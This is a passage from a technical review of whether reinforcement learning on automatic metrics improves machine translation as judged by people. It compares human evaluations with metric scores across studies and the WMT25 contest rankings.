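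Shu and colleagues describe the BLEURT gains as relative increases of 11% to 80%. These percentages mean little because this version of BLEURT has no natural zero. Scores for individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so even the Russian gain of 0.069 is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

Training with BLEURT as the reward lowered Japanese–English BLEU from 28.81 to 20.75. The translations changed by 12.3 tokens on average, in a test set whose sentences average about 26 words. They could be worded more freely or be much worse, and BLEU alone can't show which.

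The researchers therefore recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. Each pair of systems had 50 tasks in each language, and three workers judged each task. They chose the better translation, or a tie, for adequacy, fluency and coverage, which is how much of the source's information a translation keeps. People who can read the source languages are hard to find on the site, so the researchers asked workers to compare each translation with a reference translation. A task took 57 seconds on average.

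In the combined results below, each cell gives the share of tasks in which most workers preferred the first system, followed by the share in which most preferred the second. The rest were ties.

| Systems compared | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained and original | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT-trained and original | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
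| BLEURT-trained and BLEU-trained | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves adequacy and coverage, and that reward training is worthwhile with the right metric. They also cite earlier work, including Google's, as evidence that BLEU is not a useful reward. Their own ratings don't support this contrast. The BLEU-trained system leads the original system by 10 points in adequacy, and the BLEURT-trained system leads it by 2. In coverage, which the researchers call a clear improvement, both lead by 6 points. The BLEURT-trained system does slightly better when workers compare the two directly, which shows how unstable these small differences are.

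None of the combined differences is statistically reliable. With 150 tasks at most, the margin of error is about 10 or 11 points. A sign test gives p-values of about 0.08 for the BLEU-trained system's lead in adequacy, 0.8 for the BLEURT-trained system's lead in adequacy, and 0.25 for its lead in coverage. The results for single languages, with 50 tasks each, are even less certain. The largest difference is in German, where the BLEU-trained system beat the original on adequacy by 29% to 7%. On its own this would be significant, but it is the largest of 27 comparisons, and one or two of them should reach significance by chance.

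An evaluation of this size can still rule out a severe loss of quality. On Japanese–English, where BLEU fell by 8 points, raters preferred the BLEURT-trained system on adequacy in 26% of comparisons and the original in 29%. On fluency, they preferred the BLEURT-trained system in 24% and the original in 22%. The margin of error is about 20 points, so a moderate loss or gain is possible, but a system that wrote hotel reviews instead of translations, as in the previous section, would have lost almost every comparison. Most of the fall in BLEU therefore probably reflects different wording.

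The researchers also examined 40 translations themselves, choosing cases where BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 of them better than the original system's output, 10 similar and 5 worse. This supports BLEURT over BLEU where the two disagree, but it doesn't measure the effect of training, because the sample excludes every sentence whose BLEURT score fell.

Judging against a reference also weakens the evaluation, because it rewards translations that resemble the reference, as BLEU does, and hides any mistake that the reference shares. The researchers would have needed about 350 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true net preference of 10 points, and about 1,400 tasks to detect one of 5 points.

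### Professional translators and token-level rewards

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported a more favourable result in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. ReST is based on growing-batch reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on a stored batch of its own outputs instead of sampling new ones at every step. It raised reward-model scores, and human raters also judged its translations to be better than those of a supervised system, so the gain is unlikely to have come entirely from exploiting the reward model. The result doesn't show how much of the score increase reflected better translations, since a translation can improve a little while its score improves a lot.

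*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that allows a more detailed comparison of scores and ratings. It gives each token its own reward, because a sentence-level reward reinforces wrong words along with right ones. The rewards are based on xCOMET, a learned metric that marks the errors in a translation and classifies each as minor, major or critical. A token outside any error earns 8 points, and a token inside one earns 4, 2 or 1, depending on severity.

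Suppose a system translates the sentence about the delayed train as "The train is two weeks late because of the storm", and xCOMET marks "weeks" as a major error. With a sentence-level reward, all ten words share one score. With token-level rewards, "weeks" earns 2 and the others earn 8. The training algorithm, a version of PPO, has a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. For each token it computes

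$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ are the predictions before and after it. If the network expected every remaining word to earn 8, then $V_{t+1} - V_t = -8$ and $\delta_t = 2 - 8 = -6$ for "weeks". For a correct word it is 0. The advantage of a token adds the $\delta$ values of later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance, so a word can also receive some blame for an error that follows it. In this way, the update mainly discourages the wrong word and the choices just before it.

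The gain depends on how many points each error severity is assigned. On English–French, supervised training reached a COMET score of 86.01, and token-level rewards raised it to 87.17. With the standard MQM penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25, the score was 85.97, no better than supervised training. The researchers attribute this to the abrupt steps between the MQM penalties, which can make training unstable. They compared the scales on the same test set they used for their main English–French results, so some of the reported gain may come from picking the scale that scored best on that set.

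The human evaluation used a different language pair, English–German. Two professional translators, both native German speakers, rated translations of 200 randomly chosen test sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. All the systems started from Meta's NLLB, and the reward-trained ones continued from the supervised system, so the comparison isolates the reward stage. The researchers also included CPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse translations chosen by xCOMET, without sampling new outputs during training.

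| System | xCOMET (the reward) | COMET | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 95.31 | 87.02 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised only | 94.97 | 87.18 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level reward | 95.55 | 87.18 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token-level reward | 96.18 | 88.27 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators rated both reward-trained systems above the supervised one. Averaged over the two translators, the gain was 2.9 points with the sentence-level reward, about a third of the gap between the supervised system and the human references, and 2.2 points with the token-level reward, about a quarter of that gap. This is the most favourable result in this section among evaluations that isolate reward training on a reasonably strong system and use professional raters.

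The gains are close to the smallest that can be reliably detected with 200 sentences. If the differences between two systems' ratings of the same sentence have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is 2.1 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it is 3.5. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues give no intervals for these averages. The 2018 test set is another limitation, because about half of its English sentences are probably translations from German (see the section on back-translation).

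Human ratings and automatic metrics rank the methods differently. On COMET, the system trained with the token-level reward scores more than a point higher than the one trained with the sentence-level reward, which is indistinguishable from the supervised system. The translators rated the two reward-trained systems about equally and clearly preferred both to the supervised one. CPO scores higher than supervised training on xCOMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi, but not on BLEU, chrF or COMET, and both translators rated it lowest. In this one small study, a higher reward score went with better translation in two cases and with worse translation in a third.

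On English–French, the token-level reward raised BLEU from 45.63 to 46.58 but lowered chrF from 67.59 to 60.07. The researchers suggest that the system uses different words from the reference while keeping the meaning. That would lower chrF, but it should lower BLEU too, since both metrics measure overlap with the same references. A fall this large in chrF alone needs another explanation. The human evaluation did not cover French.

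A second evaluation tested whether token-level rewards help Tower, a language model specialised in translation, with longer texts. The researchers selected 50 English passages in each of four length ranges, up to 1,000 characters. The token-level system's average rating was 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-level system's, and the lead was larger for long passages. The two annotators' ratings were moderately correlated (0.59). The results favour token-level rewards over sentence-level ones, but the evaluation left out the supervised system, so it can't show whether either kind of reward improved Tower.

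### GRPO on four languages

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* includes a small human comparison of NLLB before and after GRPO, using 50 English sentences for each of four target languages. One bilingual annotator per language saw the two translations of each sentence in random order and chose the better one or marked a tie.

| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | After GRPO preferred | Original preferred | Tie |
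|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

The Chinese preference is far too strong to be chance, but Chinese is an unusual case because NLLB often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters. If GRPO taught the model to use the right script more often, the annotator could see that improvement at a glance, even if the translations conveyed the meaning of the source no better. Asking the annotator about script and meaning separately would have shown which had improved.

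In the other three languages combined, annotators preferred the original translation 54 times and the GRPO translation 46 times, with 41 ties. This is a net preference of 6 points against GRPO, with a margin of error of 14 points. The researchers interpret the near-equal results for Turkish and Polish as a sign that training did not make translations worse, but 50 sentences per language are too few to establish this. Their statistical test was also one-sided, so it could detect a preference for GRPO but could not detect whether training had made translations worse.

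The researchers propose that people notice gains of more than about 2 chrF++ and miss smaller ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is one successful language, which had a special problem, and three unsuccessful ones. In Bengali, the reward-trained system gained almost 2 points, yet raters voted for the original system more often. The researchers suggest that GRPO may have introduced changes in Bengali that raise metric scores but that people don't value. They describe the evaluation as a limited check, with no measure of agreement between annotators.

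The table compares the preference studies so far on a common scale, the net preference for the reward-trained system. It uses the adequacy ratings from Shu and colleagues.

| Comparison | Sentences | Net preference, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRT with BLEU, Chinese–English (evaluator 1) | 100 | +32 | 16 |
| Ranking with BLEU, three languages | up to 150 | +10 | 10 |
| Ranking with BLEURT, three languages | up to 150 | +2 | 11 |
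| GRPO, Traditional Chinese | 50 | +60 | 18 |
| GRPO, Bengali, Turkish and Polish | 141 | −6 | 14 |

The two systems that raters preferred by a large margin both had obvious faults before reward training. The other results are compatible with a modest gain and, except perhaps for the BLEU-trained Transformers, with a modest loss. The human results from the previous section only partly fit this pattern. The large preference for a GRPO-trained system in English–Kannada fits, because general models often translate Kannada badly. The large gain for DeepTrans does not fit, because English–Chinese has plentiful training data, although literary style may leave more room for visible improvement than news does.

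### Finished products

Developers of the largest reward-trained translation models often commission human ratings, but mostly to compare a finished product with other systems. These ratings help customers choose a product but give little information about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the products also differ in size, training data and supervised training.

Google's evaluation for the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* is the most thorough of these. Professional translators marked errors according to MQM in ten language pairs, on literary, news and social media texts from 2025. They saw the sentences in context, and the same translator rated every system's version of a given document, so that differences in strictness between raters would not favour one system. The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma made fewer or less serious errors than Gemma 3 of the same size in seven pairs.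 It was about equal in the two pairs into German, and worse from Japanese into English, where its error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4. The researchers attribute this increase to mistranslated names, since the other kinds of error became less frequent.

These ratings cover the supervised and reward stages together, and the supervised stage could explain much of the improvement. For that stage, Google generated 128 translations of each selected source text with its larger Gemini 2.5 Flash model and used MetricX to choose the best for training. The reward stage also used MetricX, combining its score with others, including those from two language models, one that marks errors and one that marks unnatural phrases. These two models gave token-level rewards, much as in the English–German study above.

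The same evaluation also helps test the metrics, because the translators rated a smaller TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters. In the table, the MetricX and COMET scores are averages over 55 language pairs, and the MQM score is the unweighted average of the ten error scores from the human evaluation. Lower is better for MetricX and MQM.

| Model | MetricX | COMET | MQM by professional translators |
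|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |

By both metrics, the small TranslateGemma is better than the large Gemma 3, which the report presents as a gain in efficiency. The translators, however, gave the small model a worse error score in seven of the ten language pairs, an equal score in one and a better score in two. From English into Serbian, it scored 15.8 against the large model's 10.4. Some of the disagreement may come from the test material, because the automatic and human evaluations used different texts and languages. But it would also be expected if using MetricX to select data and then as a reward had inflated the small model's metric scores, including those from COMET, a related metric that was not a reward.

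Tencent's evaluation of HY-MT1.5 gives even less information about the reward stage. According to the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report*, multilingual experts rated translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 4, concentrating on passages known to cause errors. The small 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.74, compared with 2.69 for Microsoft's translator, the best of five commercial rivals, and 2.34 for Google's. But the experts did not rate any version from before reinforcement learning. Between its supervised and reward stages, the model also learned to imitate a larger Tencent model's word probabilities on about a million texts. Any of these stages could have produced the small lead over Microsoft.

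The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the preceding generation of Tencent's models, which used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET, the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a check on specialised terms. The developers added a repetition penalty after models began repeating themselves late in reward training. The report's main results again compare the finished models with competitors. High rankings in such comparisons show that a reward-trained model can translate very well, but not how much the reward training contributed. The developers' willingness to pay for it suggests that they see a benefit in internal tests, but doesn't show how large that benefit is.

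### MQM scores without human annotators

Some recent papers report scores for each training stage. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, compares its model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Because the reward was an average of chrF++ and BLEU, the comparison uses a held-out metric, xCOMET, but no human judgement. Adding human ratings to such a comparison would need no further training, since the versions from each stage already exist.

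*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* reports scores before and after reinforcement learning for a system that looks up reference material before translating. After reinforcement learning, the MQM score improved from −5.45 to −4.58 for English–Chinese and from −3.95 to −2.74 for Chinese–English, where scores closer to zero are better. BLEU fell by 2.97 and 0.29, respectively. On its face, this is the result supporters of learned rewards would predict, with fewer errors despite less overlap with the reference translations.

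An MQM score is human evidence only if people marked the errors, however, and language models now often mark them instead. *PAMT* (2026), another study of reward training, uses DeepSeek-V3 because full human annotation would be too expensive at the scale of its experiments. The researchers compared the model's labels with human MQM annotations for 3,000 translations from the 2024 WMT contest. For 87.5% of the translations, the model and the human annotators agreed on whether there was an error. The researchers accept the model's labels for measuring overall trends but say that they do not replace expert annotation.

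The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if 80% of the translations contained an error, an annotator who marked every one as faulty would agree with the experts 80% of the time. It also covers only whether an error exists, whereas an MQM score measures how many errors there are and how serious they are. The check used contest translations, but reward training can lead a system towards outputs that the automatic annotator marks incorrectly. This is especially likely when a language model also supplied part of the reward, as in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*. Readers should therefore treat a paper's MQM scores as another automatic metric unless it identifies its human annotators.

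### A decisive test

A convincing test would have people compare translations from three systems built from the same strong supervised model. The first is trained further with rewards, the second is trained further with supervision on the same source texts for the same computing time, and the third is the original model with its outputs reranked by the reward metric. If the source texts have no human translations, the second system can train on the model's own translations that the reward metric scores highest.

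Each training method needs several runs, since otherwise the raters compare two particular models rather than the two methods. This need not increase the number of ratings, because with five runs of each method, for example, the researchers can randomly choose which run translates each document.

The test documents should be originally written in the source language and recent enough that no model has seen them in training. They should cover several language pairs, including at least one that the comparison system already translates well. Professional translators should each rate every version of a document, in random order, against the source and without a reference translation. They should give an overall preference and mark errors using MQM. The preference shows whether the translation improved, and the marked errors can explain the result, as errors in names did for TranslateGemma's Japanese–English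 translations.

The researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest gain that matters. Suppose it is a net preference of 5 points and that half of all comparisons are ties. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, the number of sentences is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Sentences from the same document tend to get similar verdicts, so each one provides less information. With $m$ sentences per document and a correlation of $\rho$ between their verdicts, the required number of sentences grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For documents of 12 sentences and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, and the test needs about 3,300 sentences from 275 documents for each language pair. The English–German study of token-level rewards used less than a sixteenth as many sentences. At the pace of Shu and colleagues' crowd workers, collecting the preferences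 alone would take about 52 hours. Professional translators who also mark errors would need several times as long, but the cost would still be small compared with that of developing a large translation model.

Finally, the researchers should report the reward metric and at least one held-out metric on the same sentences that people rate. Readers could then compare how much the reward metric rises for the same gain in human preference under reward training and under continued supervised training. If it rises much more under reward training, the difference is a direct estimate of how far that training has inflated the metric.

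## Automatic and human rankings at the annual translation contest

The annual WMT contest tests many strong systems on the same new texts, though it does not isolate the effect of reward training. The organisers score the translations first with automatic metrics and then with human annotators. In 2025, developers had trained several entries on metrics like those in the automatic ranking, so comparing the two rankings gives some idea of how much such training inflates metric scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Annotators scored translations for 16 of the pairs.

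### How the organisers rank the systems

Human annotation of every system would cost too much, so the organisers use an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose which ones people see. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, explain how it works. For most language pairs it combines five metrics. xCOMET and MetricX compare the translation with a reference, and CometKiwi uses only the source. The other two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judge translations without a reference. For each metric, the organisers take a system's average score $x$ and rescale it:

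$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{maximum} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

They average each system's five values of $z$ and rescale the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets $N$, the number of systems. AutoRank is therefore a score rather than a rank, so the second-best system may have an AutoRank of 4.

English–Egyptian Arabic, with 37 systems, shows the calculation. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, trained with GRPO.

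| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT, rescaled | GPT-4.1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| xCOMET | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| MetricX | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Command A as judge | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The worst system averages −1.68, so GPT-4.1's AutoRank is

$$1 + 36 \times \frac{0.62 - 0.27}{0.62 + 1.68} \approx 6.5$$

and Shy-hunyuan-MT's is 1. Human annotators gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0 out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the instructions told annotators to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. The three trained metrics missed the problem. The two judges, whose prompt named the target language, at least preferred GPT-4.1.

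This is an extreme case, but the organisers warned that AutoRank might favour systems that rerank their outputs with quality estimation or MBR decoding, a form of metric interference. They included the language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, but some entrants had used the same judging prompt, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward.

For the human evaluation, the organisers usually choose 18 systems per language pair. They first take the eight best "constrained" systems (those with open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters) by AutoRank, and then the best of the rest. Annotators see about half of the test data, chosen because the systems' translations of it differ most. They use MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the other pairs.

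The human scores are also noisy. On passages that all annotators of a language pair scored, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese.

### Entries that used metrics

The developers say which entries used reinforcement learning, preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse translations) or reranking, but they don't always name the metric they used.

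| Entry | Parameters | Training after the supervised stage | Choice of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 7 billion | GRPO, rewarded by xCOMET and a DeepSeek-V3 judge | No reranking listed |
| Algharb | 14 billion | GRPO | MBR with a trained reranker |
| GemTrans (Google) | 27 billion | Reinforcement learning on translation metrics | Automatic post-editing |
| Yolu | 14 billion | Preference training, then DAPO, a variant of GRPO | MBR and quality estimation |
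| Wenyiil | 14 billion | Preference training | MBR and word alignment |
| CommandA-WMT (Cohere) | 111 billion | Preference training | MBR with MetricX, 20 candidates |
| Laniqo | 9 billion | Preference training | MBR and quality estimation |
| Kaze-MT | 72 and 14 billion | None | Best of 512 candidates by three quality-estimation metrics |

Another entry, HYT, used reinforcement learning but did not reach the human evaluation.

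### Changes in place

The next table shows each system's place by AutoRank and then by human score. The rankings include only the machine systems that annotators scored, 18 to 20 per language pair, and tied systems share the higher place. The last four rows are general language models, which their developers probably did not tune on these translation metrics.

| System | English–Chinese | English–Japanese | English–Russian | English–Ukrainian | Czech–German | English–Czech | Average change |
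|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 → 2 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 2 | down 2.7 |
| Algharb | 4 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 8 → 7 | 6 → 2 | 19 → 12 | 9 → 10 | up 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 8 → 6 | 11 → 13 | 7 → 14 | 8 → 5 | 9 → 9 | 6 → 14 | down 2.0 |
| Yolu | 6 → 14 | 13 → 17 | 11 → 13 | 10 → 12 | 12 → 18 | 8 → 12 | down 4.3 |
| Wenyiil | 2 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 15 → 10 | 5 → 5 | up 1.2 |
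| CommandA-WMT | 10 → 11 | 8 → 6 | 2 → 8 | 5 → 8 | 2 → 8 | 3 → 4 | down 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 1 | up 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 9 → 4 | 3 → 6 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 6 | down 0.3 |
| Claude 4 | 12 → 3 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 5 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 3 | 15 → 8 | up 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 → 5 | 9 → 8 | 10 → 6 | 9 → 10 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 | up 2.7 |

Annotators ranked four of the six metric-tuned entries lower on average than the metrics did, and two of the four general models clearly higher. But training on a metric doesn't always lead to a lower human ranking. Algharb used both GRPO and MBR, and annotators still placed it higher than the metrics did in five of the six language pairs.

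Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs, but first among machines by human score in only one, English–Korean. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its reward may explain the difference, because AutoRank uses the same judging prompt as the reward and a smaller version of its xCOMET metric. Annotators still placed it among the five best machines in 13 pairs, a strong result for a model of its size. They ranked it last for Bhojpuri, with a score of 1.7. AutoRank, which relied on chrF++ alone for that language, also placed it well behind the leaders.

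Some of these changes would happen without any tuning, since a system in first place can only stay there or fall. The organisers also used AutoRank to select systems, so those whose metric scores were high by chance were more likely to be included and then to drop.

The entries also differ in size, training data and decoding, so a drop in rank can't be attributed to reward training alone. Kaze-MT used no extra training, yet fell from fourth to ninth in Japanese–Chinese. A system may also keep its rank for reasons other than its reward. Before GRPO, Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it on translations from several leading language models, which could account for much of its quality.

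### English–Czech in full

The English–Czech results show how each metric contributes to these changes. The table lists all 19 machine systems in order of human score, with xCOMET on a scale of 0 to 100. MetricX scores closer to zero are better.

| System | Human score | AutoRank | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 3.4 | 57.4 | −6.2 | 91.5 |
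| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 1.0 | 63.9 | −5.5 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.1 | 5.1 | 56.5 | −6.5 | 87.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | 82.6 | 3.6 | 59.4 | −6.0 | 86.2 |
| Wenyiil | 82.4 | 4.5 | 58.6 | −6.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 4.0 | 57.6 | −6.6 | 89.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 80.4 | 7.1 | 54.7 | −7.1 | 84.4 |
| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 9.0 | 52.2 | −7.9 | 83.0 |
| UvA-MT | 78.6 | 6.5 | 56.2 | −6.9 | 82.9 |
| Algharb | 76.7 | 6.4 | 55.2 | −6.9 | 85.0 |
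| Command A | 76.4 | 8.8 | 52.4 | −7.6 | 82.5 |
| Yolu | 75.6 | 6.3 | 58.2 | −6.5 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 75.6 | 9.2 | 52.3 | −7.5 | 81.5 |
| GemTrans | 73.2 | 5.1 | 59.6 | −5.8 | 81.8 |
| CUNI-MH-v2 | 71.0 | 12.1 | 51.7 | −7.9 | 73.4 |
| SRPOL | 67.5 | 8.7 | 55.2 | −7.3 | 76.2 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 8.8 | 60.8 | −6.5 | 69.9 |
| TowerPlus, 9 billion | 65.8 | 11.6 | 50.5 | −7.9 | 75.8 |
| SalamandraTA | 60.3 | 10.5 | 52.8 | −7.3 | 74.5 |

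Shy-hunyuan-MT leads by 3.1 points on xCOMET, the metric closest to its reward. Laniqo is second on xCOMET, but the annotators ranked it third from last. The GPT-4.1 judge ranks Shy-hunyuan-MT third and Laniqo last, which is much closer to the human order.

A rank correlation measures how closely a metric's ranking of the systems agrees with the annotators', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

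| Score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.95 |
| Command A as judge | 0.93 |
| AutoRank | 0.80 |
| MetricX | 0.55 |
| xCOMET | 0.40 |
| CometKiwi | 0.33 |

The three trained metrics, which make up three fifths of AutoRank, were much less reliable for this pair than the language-model judges. The 2025 contest also had a separate task on evaluation metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes Cohere's entry in the next contest, reports that this task showed xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, while strong language models judge translations very well. One likely reason is that entrants tune their systems on trained metrics. The metrics may also struggle with long passages, since researchers have mostly tested them on single sentences.

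The English–Czech correlations cover only one language pair, for which the organisers list only one annotator. Both judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, ranked GPT-4.1 in the top two, but it was sixth by human score. GPT-4.1 may favour its own translations, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Command A rated them even higher relative to other systems' translations.

### Tuned entries and their base models

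The contest also allows a closer comparison than the overall ranking does, because annotators scored the original models behind two of the systems in several language pairs. Google built GemTrans from Gemma 3, and Cohere built CommandA-WMT from Command A. In the table, a higher human score and a lower AutoRank are better.

| Tuned entry | Language pair | Human score: base model | Human score: tuned | AutoRank: base model | AutoRank: tuned |
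|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemTrans | Czech–Ukrainian | 88.6 | 90.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| GemTrans | Czech–German | 82.0 | 82.6 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| GemTrans | English–Estonian | 45.9 | 51.7 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| GemTrans | English–Russian | 61.7 | 62.5 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| GemTrans | English–Czech | 75.6 | 73.2 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| CommandA-WMT | Czech–Ukrainian | 86.4 | 88.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| CommandA-WMT | Czech–German | 86.8 | 85.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
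| CommandA-WMT | English–Ukrainian | 84.0 | 86.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| CommandA-WMT | English–Italian | 73.2 | 75.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| CommandA-WMT | English–Czech | 76.4 | 82.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| CommandA-WMT | English–Egyptian Arabic | 74.0 | 34.6 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The tuned systems had better AutoRank scores in all 11 comparisons and better human scores in eight, but several of the human gains are too small to be reliable. For GemTrans, only the Estonian gain clearly separates the two systems in the official ranking. Cohere's own employees annotated the Italian translations.

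These gains come from the whole tuning process, not reinforcement learning alone. GemTrans was also trained with supervision on synthetic translations before reinforcement learning, and CommandA-WMT reasoned step by step and reranked its outputs.

In English–Czech, the trained metrics improved by almost the same amount for both entries. MetricX improved by 1.7 points for GemTrans and 1.6 for CommandA-WMT, and xCOMET by 7.3 and 7.0. But the human score fell by 2.4 for GemTrans and rose by 6.2 for CommandA-WMT. The GPT-4.1 judge's score changes were closer to the human ones, with gains of 0.3 and 3.7.

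The scores for each type of text suggest a narrower problem than the reward hacking this result seems to show. On literary text, Gemma 3 scored 85.1 and GemTrans 55.3. On the other four types of text, GemTrans scored an average of 4.5 points higher than Gemma 3, close to CommandA-WMT's gain of 4.8 on those texts. In English–Russian, GemTrans similarly lost 23 points on literary text but gained an average of 7.5 on the rest. The literary test consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, so a single repeated mistake could lower the score for much of it. In these two language pairs, that story had a large influence on how GemTrans compared with its base model.

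GemTrans's developers had adjusted the mix of rewards towards a freer style, accepting some risk to accuracy. A second evaluation of English–Serbian suggests that they got both the freer style and a loss of accuracy. A researcher with translation experience marked errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages in 40 documents. The idiomatic passages made up 5.7% of the words in GemTrans's translations, 4.2% in the human ones, 3.6% in Gemini's and 0.3% in Claude's. GemTrans had errors in 9.6% of its words, compared with 5.8% for Gemini.

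The same check raises doubts about some official scores. The researcher found correct passages marked as errors and nonexistent words left unmarked. Claude's score on these documents dropped from 85.9 in the official evaluation to 63.2 in the check, while Shy-hunyuan-MT's barely changed, from 86.4 to 85.8. The official scores may therefore have been too high for a general model, at least in Serbian.

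### The 2024 and 2026 contests

The organisers also used AutoRank to select systems in 2024, but with fewer metrics. Bias from reranking was already a concern, and Pombal and colleagues tested their correction on a COMET-reranked entry from that contest. In 2025 the organisers added more metrics and language-model judges, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still led almost every automatic ranking.

The organisers changed the procedure for the 2026 contest, held in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. Under the rules published by WMT (2026), people were to evaluate all primary entries except broken ones, so a system no longer needed high metric scores to reach the annotators. A sampling method would allocate the annotation effort during the evaluation. The organisers also planned contrastive evaluation and decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. According to the programme in Machine Translate's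 *WMT26*, the findings paper that opened the conference is about the human evaluation.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked the 2026 systems in 21 language pairs without human scores. It put two entries, Wayfinder and Lumen, near the top with GPT 5.5. This ranking can't show whether people prefer those systems, and it may be biased. One explanation the judge's developers consider for how it ranked human translations is that it penalises freer wording more than wording close to the source.

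Language-model judges were the more reliable part of AutoRank for English–Czech in 2025, but entrants now also use them to choose translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate a series of candidates for each passage. Other language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best. In tests on the 2025 data, this selected better translations than scoring each candidate separately. A similar judge may now overrate such a system, just as xCOMET probably overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT. The agreement of 0.93 to 0.95 between judges and annotators came from a contest in which few entrants had optimised for such judges, and may be lower in later ones.
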